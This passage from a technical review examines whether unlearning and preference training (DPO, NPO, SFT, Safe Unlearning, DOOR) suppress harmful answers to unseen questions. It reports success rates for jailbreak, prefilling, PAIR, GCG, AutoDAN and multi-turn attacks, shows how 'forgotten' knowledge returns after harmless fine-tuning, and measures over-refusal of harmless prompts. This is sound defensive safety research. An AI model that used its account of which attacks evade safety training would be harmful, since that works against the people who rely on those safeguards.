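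The zero needs some caution because the model also lost much that it should have kept. On questions about the other authors, its word overlap with the correct answers was 0.41 after training on varied questions, compared with 0.10 after ordinary unlearning. In the *ReLearn* experiments, the same type of model scored 0.96 on TOFU's retain data before any unlearning. A model that has trouble with all the authors will naturally fail on the ten it was meant to forget. General knowledge held up better, with no real difference between the two versions.

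The names also came back after harmless training. Yoon and colleagues fine-tuned an unlearned model on name questions about other authors, and after 23 steps the model gave the forgotten names at a rate of 0.8. Fine-tuning on other facts about the forgotten authors recovered none of them, even after 47 steps, so the recovery depended on the form of the sentences rather than their subject.

In the same test, models trained with DPO to prefer a refusal over the real answer stopped giving the names sooner than models trained with gradient ascent or NPO. But they recovered the names almost completely within a few steps of harmless fine-tuning, while the other models were more resistant. This may be the paper's most relevant result for safety training, because developers use DPO in much the same way. It suggests that much of DPO's effect is a tendency to refuse, which further training on ordinary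 answers can overwrite.

### What carries over to harmful answers

The closest evidence on dangerous content comes from WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology and computer security. For biology, training suppresses passages from scientific articles, which have a very different form from the test questions. Li and colleagues report that NPO cut the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, an open model, from 0.64 to 0.27 on the biology questions and from 0.45 to 0.30 on the security ones. Guessing would give 0.25. The suppression clearly carried over to a different form of text, but accuracy on general-knowledge questions also fell, from 0.58 to 0.44, so some of the effect came from damage to the whole model.

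Yoon and colleagues found that such losses can also be easy to reverse. They used gradient ascent on a few paragraphs of a biochemistry review until the same model could no longer answer questions about them. Then they fine-tuned it on nonsense text that kept the paragraphs' sentence structure but replaced every answer with an unrelated word. After about 24 steps, the model answered almost as well as it had before unlearning.

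The TOFU results transfer less directly to long harmful answers. A memorized TOFU answer can hold most of the probability for its question, so suppressing it frees much more probability for other outputs than suppressing a long harmful answer does. Squeezing can still shift probability at single positions, for example from one compliant opening to another. Otherwise, whether paraphrases of a harmful answer become more or less likely would depend mostly on the parameters they share with it.

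A model with safety training can also refuse, a likely alternative that TOFU models lack. Squeezing favours whichever opening the model already prefers, so the rewording failure should be worst for models that usually comply, which need the training most. This is an inference from the one-word formula. A strong tendency to refuse is not reliable protection either, since Razin and colleagues' models started out refusing most prompts and their refusals still became rarer.

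Harmful knowledge is also harder to isolate than an invented biography. A model learns it in pretraining from many sources and in many wordings, so there is usually no model retrained without it to compare with. A harmful procedure takes many sentences to describe, and a version with a few steps changed may be just as dangerous. Judging whether two answers have the same content is easy when the answer is a language or a name, but much harder when it is a set of instructions.

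None of the experiments above tracked rewordings of a harmful answer. Ren and Sutherland describe even the rejected responses in their data as less preferred but still reasonable. A direct test would suppress one harmful answer per prompt and leave out the chosen response, so that a drop in the rewordings could not come from a refusal becoming more likely. The suppressed answers would need to include some that the model often produces and some that it rarely does, since squeezing predicts different results for the two.

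The paraphrases would need to come from several sources, such as people and a few unrelated models, because of the style effect that Ren and Sutherland found. Each paraphrase would need a matching harmless text in the same form. If the likelihood of both fell equally, the model would have learned to avoid a style.

Measuring likelihoods would not be enough, because a model can switch to a wording the researchers did not list. They would also have to sample new answers, have a judge check them for the original method, and repeat the sampling with the first words of the suppressed answer already supplied. In Yoon and colleagues' experiment, that last step distinguished a forgotten name from a hidden one.

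## Answers to harmful questions outside the training data

In the experiments below, suppression extended to harmful questions outside the training data, often strongly. Razin and colleagues' models refused less after DPO, but most of their training pairs contained two refusals, whereas these experiments pair a refusal with a harmful answer or suppress harmful answers alone. It is harder to tell what the models learned, because a model can get the same score by losing harmful content, refusing more readily or avoiding a certain style of writing.

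### A hundred training questions and a hundred new ones

The most thorough test is in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, by Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024). (They are a different group from the one that introduced NPO.) They randomly split the 200 standard requests in HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, into 100 for training and 100 for testing.

For each training request, GPT-4o wrote a refusal with reasons, and an "uncensored" version of Llama-3-8B wrote a harmful answer. The researchers checked every text by hand and resampled the unsuitable ones. They also mixed in 1,000 harmless multi-turn conversations as retain data. The training set contained no jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request or manipulate the model into answering it).

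They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 for four passes. SFT raised the likelihood of the refusals only. DPO used the refusal as the chosen response and the harmful answer as the rejected one, with a large or a small $\beta$. Their method, Safe Unlearning, applied NPO to the harmful answers and added an SFT term for the refusals. All the methods also used the retain data.

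The attacks on the trained models included ten hand-written disguises for harmful requests, such as role play. They also included PAIR, which uses a second model to keep rewriting a request until it works, and prefilling, which forces the reply to begin with a compliant phrase. A classifier with a reported accuracy of about 94.5% judged the replies. The table gives attack success on the 100 unseen questions and the perplexity of harmful answers to them.

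| Training | Llama, no disguise | Llama, hand-written disguises | Llama, PAIR | Llama, prefilling | Llama, perplexity | Mistral, hand-written disguises | Mistral, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain data only | 25.0% | 67.8% | 80.0% | 87.0% | 1.71 | 74.2% | 1.84 |
| SFT | 17.0% | 54.3% | 69.0% | 88.0% | 1.74 | 27.3% | 1.96 |
| DPO, large $\beta$ | 0% | 24.1% | 48.0% | 12.0% | 2.2 | 7.7% | 39.9 |
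| DPO, small $\beta$ | 0% | 0.2% | 14.0% | 0% | 855,000 | 0.4% | 16,700,000 |
| NPO with refusal term | 0% | 0.8% | 15.0% | 0% | 589,000 | 1.7% | 763,000 |

The top row shows the original model after Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned it on the harmless conversations to make it comparable with the others. They note that this may have weakened its safety training. With ten disguises for each of 100 questions, there are 1,000 replies, so 0.2% and 0.8% are two and eight replies. The classifier makes more mistakes than that, so these results don't show which of the two best methods is better. The gap between them and SFT is far too large for classifier errors to explain.

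The NPO variant did only slightly better on the questions it had trained on. On Llama, hand-written disguises succeeded 0.1% of the time for those questions and 0.8% for unseen ones. The effect also held on Qwen2.5 models with 3, 14 and 32 billion parameters, where the NPO variant cut the same disguises' success rate on unseen questions from 42.7–45.5% to 0.2–0.6%.

The experiment tests a narrower claim than the paper's title, which suggests that a model trained to forget how to steal also forgets how to make a bomb. The training set was a random half of a varied benchmark, not a set of questions about theft, so a typical test question, though new, probably had a training question on a similar subject. Suppression may spread less to a kind of harm that the training data leave out entirely.

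### Weak and strong DPO

The two DPO settings gave very different results because $\beta$ determines how quickly the weight on each pair shrinks as the margin $m$ grows. This weight, $\sigma(-\beta m)$, falls to 1% when $\beta m$ reaches about 4.6. For example, that takes a margin of 4.6 nats if $\beta=1$, 46 nats if $\beta=0.1$ and 460 nats if $\beta=0.01$. DPO is therefore weaker with a large $\beta$, because it stops lowering the harmful answer much earlier than with a small one.

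After weak DPO, the perplexity of harmful answers on Llama was 2.2, compared with 1.71 for the model trained only on retain data. The difference is about 0.25 nats per token, or about 50 nats over a 200-token answer, which makes that answer about $5\times10^{21}$ times less likely. After strong DPO, the log-likelihood of the same answer is about 2,600 nats lower.

The perplexities also show how much of the suppression carried over. With weak DPO on Llama, answers to training questions lost about 0.41 nats per token and answers to unseen questions about 0.25, or about 60% as much. With strong DPO the two figures were 13.6 and 13.1, so nearly all of the drop carried over. (This is arithmetic from the reported perplexities.)

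The highest perplexities are too high to be explained by simple forgetting. Llama-3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity of about 128,000 on any text. Strong DPO raised perplexity on harmful answers to 855,000. A model that had never read anything about crime could still easily predict the grammar and most of the words in these answers, so its perplexity would be far below 128,000. The trained model has instead learned to give its probability to other tokens when processing this kind of text.

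Zhang and colleagues conclude that a defence has to raise the perplexity of harmful answers a lot to lower attack success. This holds at the extremes, but perplexity predicts attack success only loosely in between. They also tested RMU, which replaces a model's hidden states on harmful text with a random vector instead of lowering likelihoods. On Mistral, RMU raised the perplexity of unseen harmful answers to 4,580, but the hand-written disguises still worked 14.6% of the time. Weak DPO raised it only to 39.9, and the disguises worked 7.7% of the time. SFT hardly changed Mistral's perplexity but cut their success from 74.2% to 27.3%.

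### Why suppression might spread to new questions

Zhang and colleagues observe that jailbreak prompts can disguise a request for harmful instructions as a story, a coding task or a game, but the resulting instructions are much the same. When they plotted the hidden states of the original Llama, plain harmful questions sat close together, while the same questions inside jailbreak prompts formed separate groups. SFT teaches the model to refuse questions in the region it was trained on, and disguised questions fall outside that region. Lowering the likelihood of harmful answers instead targets the answers, which change little when the question is disguised.

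That accounts for disguised versions of the training questions. For unseen questions, the researchers point to similarities between harmful answers. In the original model, the hidden states for harmful answers to different questions formed one group and those for harmless answers another. They propose that suppressing some harmful answers also lowers the likelihood of the others in the group. The idea is sound in principle because, by the coupling rule, texts that are similar in the right way lose probability together.

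Their evidence for this grouping is a two-dimensional t-SNE map of the hidden state at the last token of each answer. Such maps can exaggerate how separate groups are, and the harmful and harmless answers differed in subject and perhaps in format as well as in harmfulness. The grouping could reflect a shared representation of harm, but it could also come from t-SNE, subject or format.

After Safe Unlearning, Zhang and colleagues examined the probabilities of individual words in harmful answers to unseen questions and found that almost all the specific harmful steps had become very unlikely. Some of these steps had also appeared in the training answers. For example, using false identity papers is a step in many crimes, and its probability in an answer to an unseen question fell from 0.153 to about $2\times10^{-7}$. Other words had no such obvious source, such as "criminal", whose probability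 in an answer about a violent crime fell from 0.510 to 0.00004.

Stock phrases also became less likely, but only in replies to harmful requests. In a reply to an unseen harmful request, the probability of one token in the opening "Here are some ways" fell from 0.230 to about $2\times10^{-11}$. In a reply to a question about business etiquette in Japan, the probability of "Here" barely changed, from 0.934 to 0.928. The suppression therefore depended on the model still distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

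### Could the models have learned only to refuse?

Strong DPO and the NPO variant both trained on refusals as well as harmful answers, so a general habit of refusing could explain their effect on unseen questions without the model having lost any knowledge. However, SFT on the same 100 refusals left attack success on Llama at 54.3%, so training on the refusals was not enough. When Zhang and colleagues removed the refusal term from the NPO variant, both models answered harmful questions with meaningless repetition. They give no attack success rates for these runs, but the description suggests that suppression alone stops the harmful answer and that the refusal term determines what replaces it.

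Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, had already tried suppressing harmful answers without training the model on refusals. They used gradient ascent on harmful answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, with a retain loss that kept the model close to its original predictions on ordinary questions. On 200 unseen harmful prompts, the share of harmful replies fell from 53% to 3% in OPT-1.3B, from 52.5% to 4% in OPT-2.7B and from 51.5% to 1% in Llama-2-7B. The suppression clearly extended to new prompts, and learned refusals cannot explain it.

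Most of the new replies were blank space or nonsense, which counts as harmless. Yao and colleagues openly accept this, since they aimed to stop harmful output with little computation. Fine-tuning OPT-2.7B on ordinary books, with no suppression, cut its harmful replies to unseen prompts from 52.5% to 16%, so part of the drop in that model did not come from suppressing harmful answers. The same control changed nothing in Llama-2, so the drop there is easier to attribute to suppression.

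A different experiment in the same paper makes it doubtful that the models forgot harmful content. Yao and colleagues applied gradient ascent to false answers to misleading questions, then tested the models on other misleading questions. Llama-2's rate of false answers fell from 45.5% to 8.5%. Forgetting one false statement cannot remove an unrelated one, so shared content cannot explain the drop. The researchers agree, and suggest that the model only has to recognise the kind of question it trained on and stop answering it. The same may have happened with harmful questions, which are at least as easy to recognise as a type.

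They also found that a model can learn a shortcut based on format. If the suppressed examples are questions with answers and the retain data are, say, passages from books, the model may learn to treat every question as forbidden. Zhang and colleagues' models could have learned a similar shortcut, because the retain data were multi-turn conversations and the harmful requests were single instructions. But the models kept their ordinary abilities on tests with single questions, so they were not simply relying on the number of turns.

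### Refusals that start in the middle of an answer

SFT did badly in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, but the version they tested may have been a weak form of refusal training. All the refusals came at the start of a reply, so the training did nothing to stop an attack that gets past the start. In *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse both at the start of a reply and after a few tokens of a harmful answer. They used 400 harmful questions and 400 harmless examples. The original model wrote the refusals, and a copy fine-tuned to comply wrote the harmful answers.

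They compared this kind of SFT with DPO and with a method they call DOOR, which adds NPO on the harmful answers to the SFT term. The table gives the success of three attacks. The prefilling test used SORRY-Bench questions that were not in the training data. GCG and AutoDAN, which search automatically for prompts that make a model comply, used questions from HarmBench.

| Model | Training | Prefilling | GCG | AutoDAN |
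|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | none | 54.7% | 30.7% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | SFT, including mid-answer refusals | 7.1% | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 13.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 9.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B-It | none | 34.6% | 19.0% | 9.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B-It | SFT, including mid-answer refusals | 1.0% | 15.6% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B-It | DPO | 6.0% | 14.8% | 4.8% |
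| Gemma-2-2B-It | DOOR | 0.9% | 10.6% | 1.5% |

Here SFT was better than DPO against prefilling and about as good against GCG. This SFT also did much better against prefilling than Zhang and colleagues' (7.1% vs. 88%). The models, questions and judges differ, but the mid-answer refusals are the most likely cause of the gap, because Zhao and colleagues found that models trained without them were much easier to attack by prefilling.

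Comparing DOOR with SFT isolates the effect of adding suppression to good refusal training. Suppression lowered the success rate of GCG attacks by about five percentage points on both models, and that of prefilling attacks by between 0.1 and 1.6 points. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, adding NPO to their weaker SFT cut GCG success on Llama from 68% to 4%. Better refusal training may be able to achieve much of that reduction too.

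Zhao and colleagues attribute DPO's poor results to its push on the refusal, which fades once the gap between the two responses is wide, even if the refusal is still unlikely. An SFT term keeps raising the refusal's probability until the model is nearly certain to refuse. They describe their own loss's push on the refusal's score as constant, but their formula also pushes down every answer, including the refusal, in proportion to its probability. The net push therefore fades, but only when the refusal is already likely. They add that DPO does not penalize unseen answers, so an update can also make one of them more likely, as the coupling rule allows.

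Their measurements support the first part. After a harmful opening, the DPO model gave the words of a refusal a lower probability than the original model did. They did not directly measure whether unseen answers gained probability. Their DPO model was still safer than the original against all three attacks, so if probability did shift to unseen harmful answers, the effect was smaller than the overall gain in safety.

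### Could the models have lost only the opening phrases?

Harmful answers to very different questions often begin alike, so suppressing "Here are the steps" in 100 answers would also suppress it in answers to other questions. This would affect many unseen questions even if the rest of each answer stayed as likely as before.

For strong DPO and the NPO variant, a lower probability for the opening tokens can't be the whole explanation. If training lowered the first token of a 200-token answer to a probability of $10^{-11}$ and changed nothing else, the answer's total loss would rise by about 25 nats, and its perplexity would rise from 1.71 to about 1.94. A perplexity in the hundreds of thousands requires large drops in probability throughout the answer. The prefilling attack is further evidence, because it supplies the opening and both methods still held attack success on unseen questions at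 0%.

The opening matters more for weak DPO, because its 50-nat drop could fall entirely on the first few words. Zhao and colleagues compared their trained models with the originals token by token and found that DPO (with $\beta=0.5$) and NPO mainly changed the first few tokens, whereas SFT with mid-answer refusals also changed deeper positions. Prefilling worked 21% of the time on Zhao and colleagues' DPO-trained Llama model and 12% on Zhang and colleagues' weak DPO model, compared with more than half the time before training, so even mild DPO had some effect past the opening.

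Low probability deep in a harmful answer doesn't prove that the model has lost the content. If the model tends to break off into a refusal at every point in the answer, each next harmful word is unlikely and perplexity is high throughout. Mid-answer refusal training aims to produce this tendency. The knowledge can remain intact, as it did for the TOFU names that came back after harmless fine-tuning.

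### Could the models have learned to avoid one writer's style?

The same uncensored Llama wrote both the harmful answers used for training and those on which Zhang and colleagues measured perplexity. Ren and Sutherland found that models treat texts written by the same model as very similar regardless of content, so a model could have learned to avoid this Llama's style. The perplexity figures cannot distinguish avoiding the style from avoiding harmful content. With strong DPO, 97% of the drop on training answers carried over to unseen ones, which is about what an effect of style would produce.

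Attack success is a better test because it depends on what the trained model itself writes. If training had only made the uncensored model's style unlikely, the trained model could still comply in its own style. Llama-3.1 is closely related to the uncensored model, so the two may write in much the same style. But suppression also reduced attack success on Mistral and Qwen, which come from other developers. The effect is therefore unlikely to be just a matter of style, although all these models tend to write instructions as numbered steps with similar headings.

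The researchers also tested harmless questions on the same subjects. GPT-4o wrote 100 of them, each based on a harmful question and its answer, for example one about legal uses of a tool that a harmful answer had recommended. After Safe Unlearning, Llama gave detailed and useful replies to 97 of them and Mistral to 99. The models could still give ordinary facts and write structured explanations, so if they avoided a style, they did so only for harmful requests.

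None of these results shows whether the training suppresses harmful content itself or only familiar-sounding answers to harmful requests. It would help to also measure perplexity on harmful answers that people or unrelated models wrote to the unseen questions, and on harmless answers from the uncensored Llama. If perplexity jumped for the harmful answers and stayed low for the harmless ones, that would rule out style as the explanation.

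### Other models, reworded questions

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeLLM*, compared their method with SFT and DPO on three older models, using 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark. They also tested unseen questions from other benchmarks. Their method detects harmful output, traces it to particular layers and edits the weights there, without training on a likelihood loss. It still made harmful text extremely unlikely, with perplexities in the millions on unseen questions.

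The figures below are attack success rates with jailbreak prompts. Without any of this training, the rates were between 72% and 90%. "Reworded" means new phrasings of harmful questions. The last two columns cover questions from two other sources.

| Model | Training | Original questions | Reworded | StrongREJECT | GPTFuzzer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | SFT | 57.1% | 60.2% | 66.1% | 48.8% |
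| Vicuna-7B | DPO | 6.2% | 7.9% | 21.9% | 11.7% |
| Vicuna-7B | SafeLLM | 4.2% | 4.9% | 6.2% | 6.5% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | SFT | 30.1% | 35.8% | 71.5% | 34.6% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | DPO | 8.8% | 15.5% | 24.5% | 12.7% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | SafeLLM | 5.1% | 4.8% | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| GPT-J-6B | SFT | 34.6% | 50.8% | 39.1% | 42.3% |
| GPT-J-6B | DPO | 12.7% | 20.3% | 14.5% | 14.6% |
| GPT-J-6B | SafeLLM | 5.1% | 5.3% | 6.8% | 5.7% |

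DPO also carried over to unseen questions here, but less completely than in Zhang and colleagues' strong setting. Rewording only the questions, rather than the answers as in the previous section, made attacks on the DPO models about 25% to 75% more successful, which suggests that part of DPO's effect depended on how the questions were worded. Higher perplexity on harmful answers again did not mean greater safety. On Vicuna, the harmful answers to the StrongREJECT questions had a perplexity of 870,000, and attacks succeeded 21.9% of the time. For the GPTFuzzer questions, the perplexity was only 270, but attacks succeeded 11.7% of the time.

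Li and colleagues also ran Zhang and colleagues' NPO variant on the same models. For both Vicuna and Llama-2, attack success on unseen questions was 6.9% on StrongREJECT and 6.7% on GPTFuzzer. For GPT-J, it was 7.1% and 7.4%. This is useful confirmation from a separate group that had no interest in making a rival method look good.

The paper's finer comparisons are less reliable. It claims that SafeLLM has the lowest attack success rate in every case, but on Llama-2 the NPO variant had a lower rate on StrongREJECT, at 6.9% against 7.9%. One caption also describes low perplexity on harmful text as a sign of stronger suppression, when stronger suppression would raise perplexity. These errors do not affect the large differences between SFT, DPO and the other methods.

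### When training on the answers is not enough

Gradient ascent can make the harmful training answers very unlikely well before the model behaves safely. Yao and colleagues found that after about 200 batches, OPT-1.3B's loss on those answers had risen to about 60. Whether that figure is a sum over the answer or an average per token, the model had practically no chance of generating those answers. But the model still gave harmful replies to harmful prompts, and stopped only after about 1,000 batches, when it produced nothing but blank space.

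Early in the run, training mostly suppressed the texts it targeted, and the model could still produce many other harmful answers. The suppression spread to other texts later. The researchers advise continuing for three to five times as many batches after the loss has shot up. Weak and strong DPO differ in a similar way. Strong DPO keeps lowering the likelihood of the trained answers long after the model has become very unlikely to produce them, and it was the setting with a nearly complete effect on unseen questions.

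Running gradient ascent for longer is risky. Without a retain loss, the same 1,000 batches made the model answer ordinary questions with nonsense as well. Zhao and colleagues also found that gradient ascent badly lowered their models' scores on two tests of general ability, and they advise against using it for safety training.

### False refusals

Strong suppression made models refuse more harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues used 250 prompts from XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. Llama refused 4.0% of them when trained only on retain data, 8.8% with weak DPO, 35.6% with strong DPO and 29.6% with the NPO variant.

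The increase in false refusals varied by model. On Mistral, the false refusal rate rose from 2.8% to 24.4% with strong DPO but only to 7.2% with the NPO variant, which was nearly as safe. Circuit Breaker, a method that pushes the hidden states for harmful answers away from their original direction and doesn't train on refusals, left Llama's rate at 5.2%. The hand-written disguises succeeded against it 3.9% of the time on unseen questions. The trained model often replied to harmful requests with nonsense, so it avoided false refusals partly by not learning to refuse. This fits the idea that the refusal term causes much of the over-caution, although the methods differ in other ways too.

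The false refusals did not show up in scores on general tests. On MT-Bench, where a judge rates replies to ordinary instructions, Llama scored 6.74 before safety training and 6.95 after strong DPO. The retain data were largely responsible for preserving general performance. Without them, the NPO variant's score dropped from 6.78 to 3.23. Zhang and colleagues expect that adding harmless but dangerous-sounding questions to the retain data would reduce false refusals.

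Zhao and colleagues report smaller changes on XSTest, such as a rise from 40.9% to 45.6% for DPO on Llama, but their starting rate is ten times Zhang and colleagues'. The two groups must be counting refusals differently or using different prompts, so only changes within each study mean much. In both studies, DPO caused more false refusals than SFT did.

### Requests that still got through

PAIR, the most successful attack on the best methods, still worked on 14% or 15% of unseen questions for Llama and 25% or 26% for Mistral. Zhang and colleagues found that many of the failures were open-ended requests, such as requests for a persuasive article that belittles a group of people or denies the scale of an atrocity. They sampled two answers to a request for weapon instructions and two to a request for an article of this kind. The instructions shared materials and steps, while the articles used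 quite different arguments.

The shared-content explanation predicts this result. A given device can be built in only a limited number of ways, so suppressing a few descriptions of it also suppresses most of the others, but a prejudiced essay can draw on almost any argument. A simple habit of refusing does not easily explain the result, because it should apply to essays as readily as to instructions. However, a model could also find such essays harder to recognise as harmful, so this evidence is only suggestive.

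The researchers then used a broader benchmark, AIR-Bench 2024, to attack the Llama model trained with the NPO variant, with 15 questions from each of 16 risk categories. Many of the failures involved implicit harm. For example, sorting people's profiles by nationality may be discriminatory even if no single sentence in the answer is dangerous. In other failures, whether the answer was harmful depended on context or on a developer's policy. Instructions for a chemical sprayer could help a farmer or an attacker, and a dating script for young adults may be acceptable under one policy but not another. A model trained to suppress plainly criminal answers is unlikely to treat these replies as similar.

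Most of the training methods gave little protection against multi-turn attacks. Zhao and colleagues built dialogues of up to ten turns that begin harmlessly and gradually become more harmful. On Llama, these attacks succeeded 52.1% of the time against the original model, 52.1% after DPO, 51.1% after SFT and 48.9% after DOOR. A version of DOOR that puts more weight on the key words of a refusal lowered the rate to 44.7%. On Gemma, the same version lowered it from 55.4% to 34.7%. The researchers suspect the attacks still worked because the training data contained no long conversations. The earlier replies in these dialogues also came from the original model, so by the last turn each trained model was continuing a conversation in which it appeared to have cooperated.
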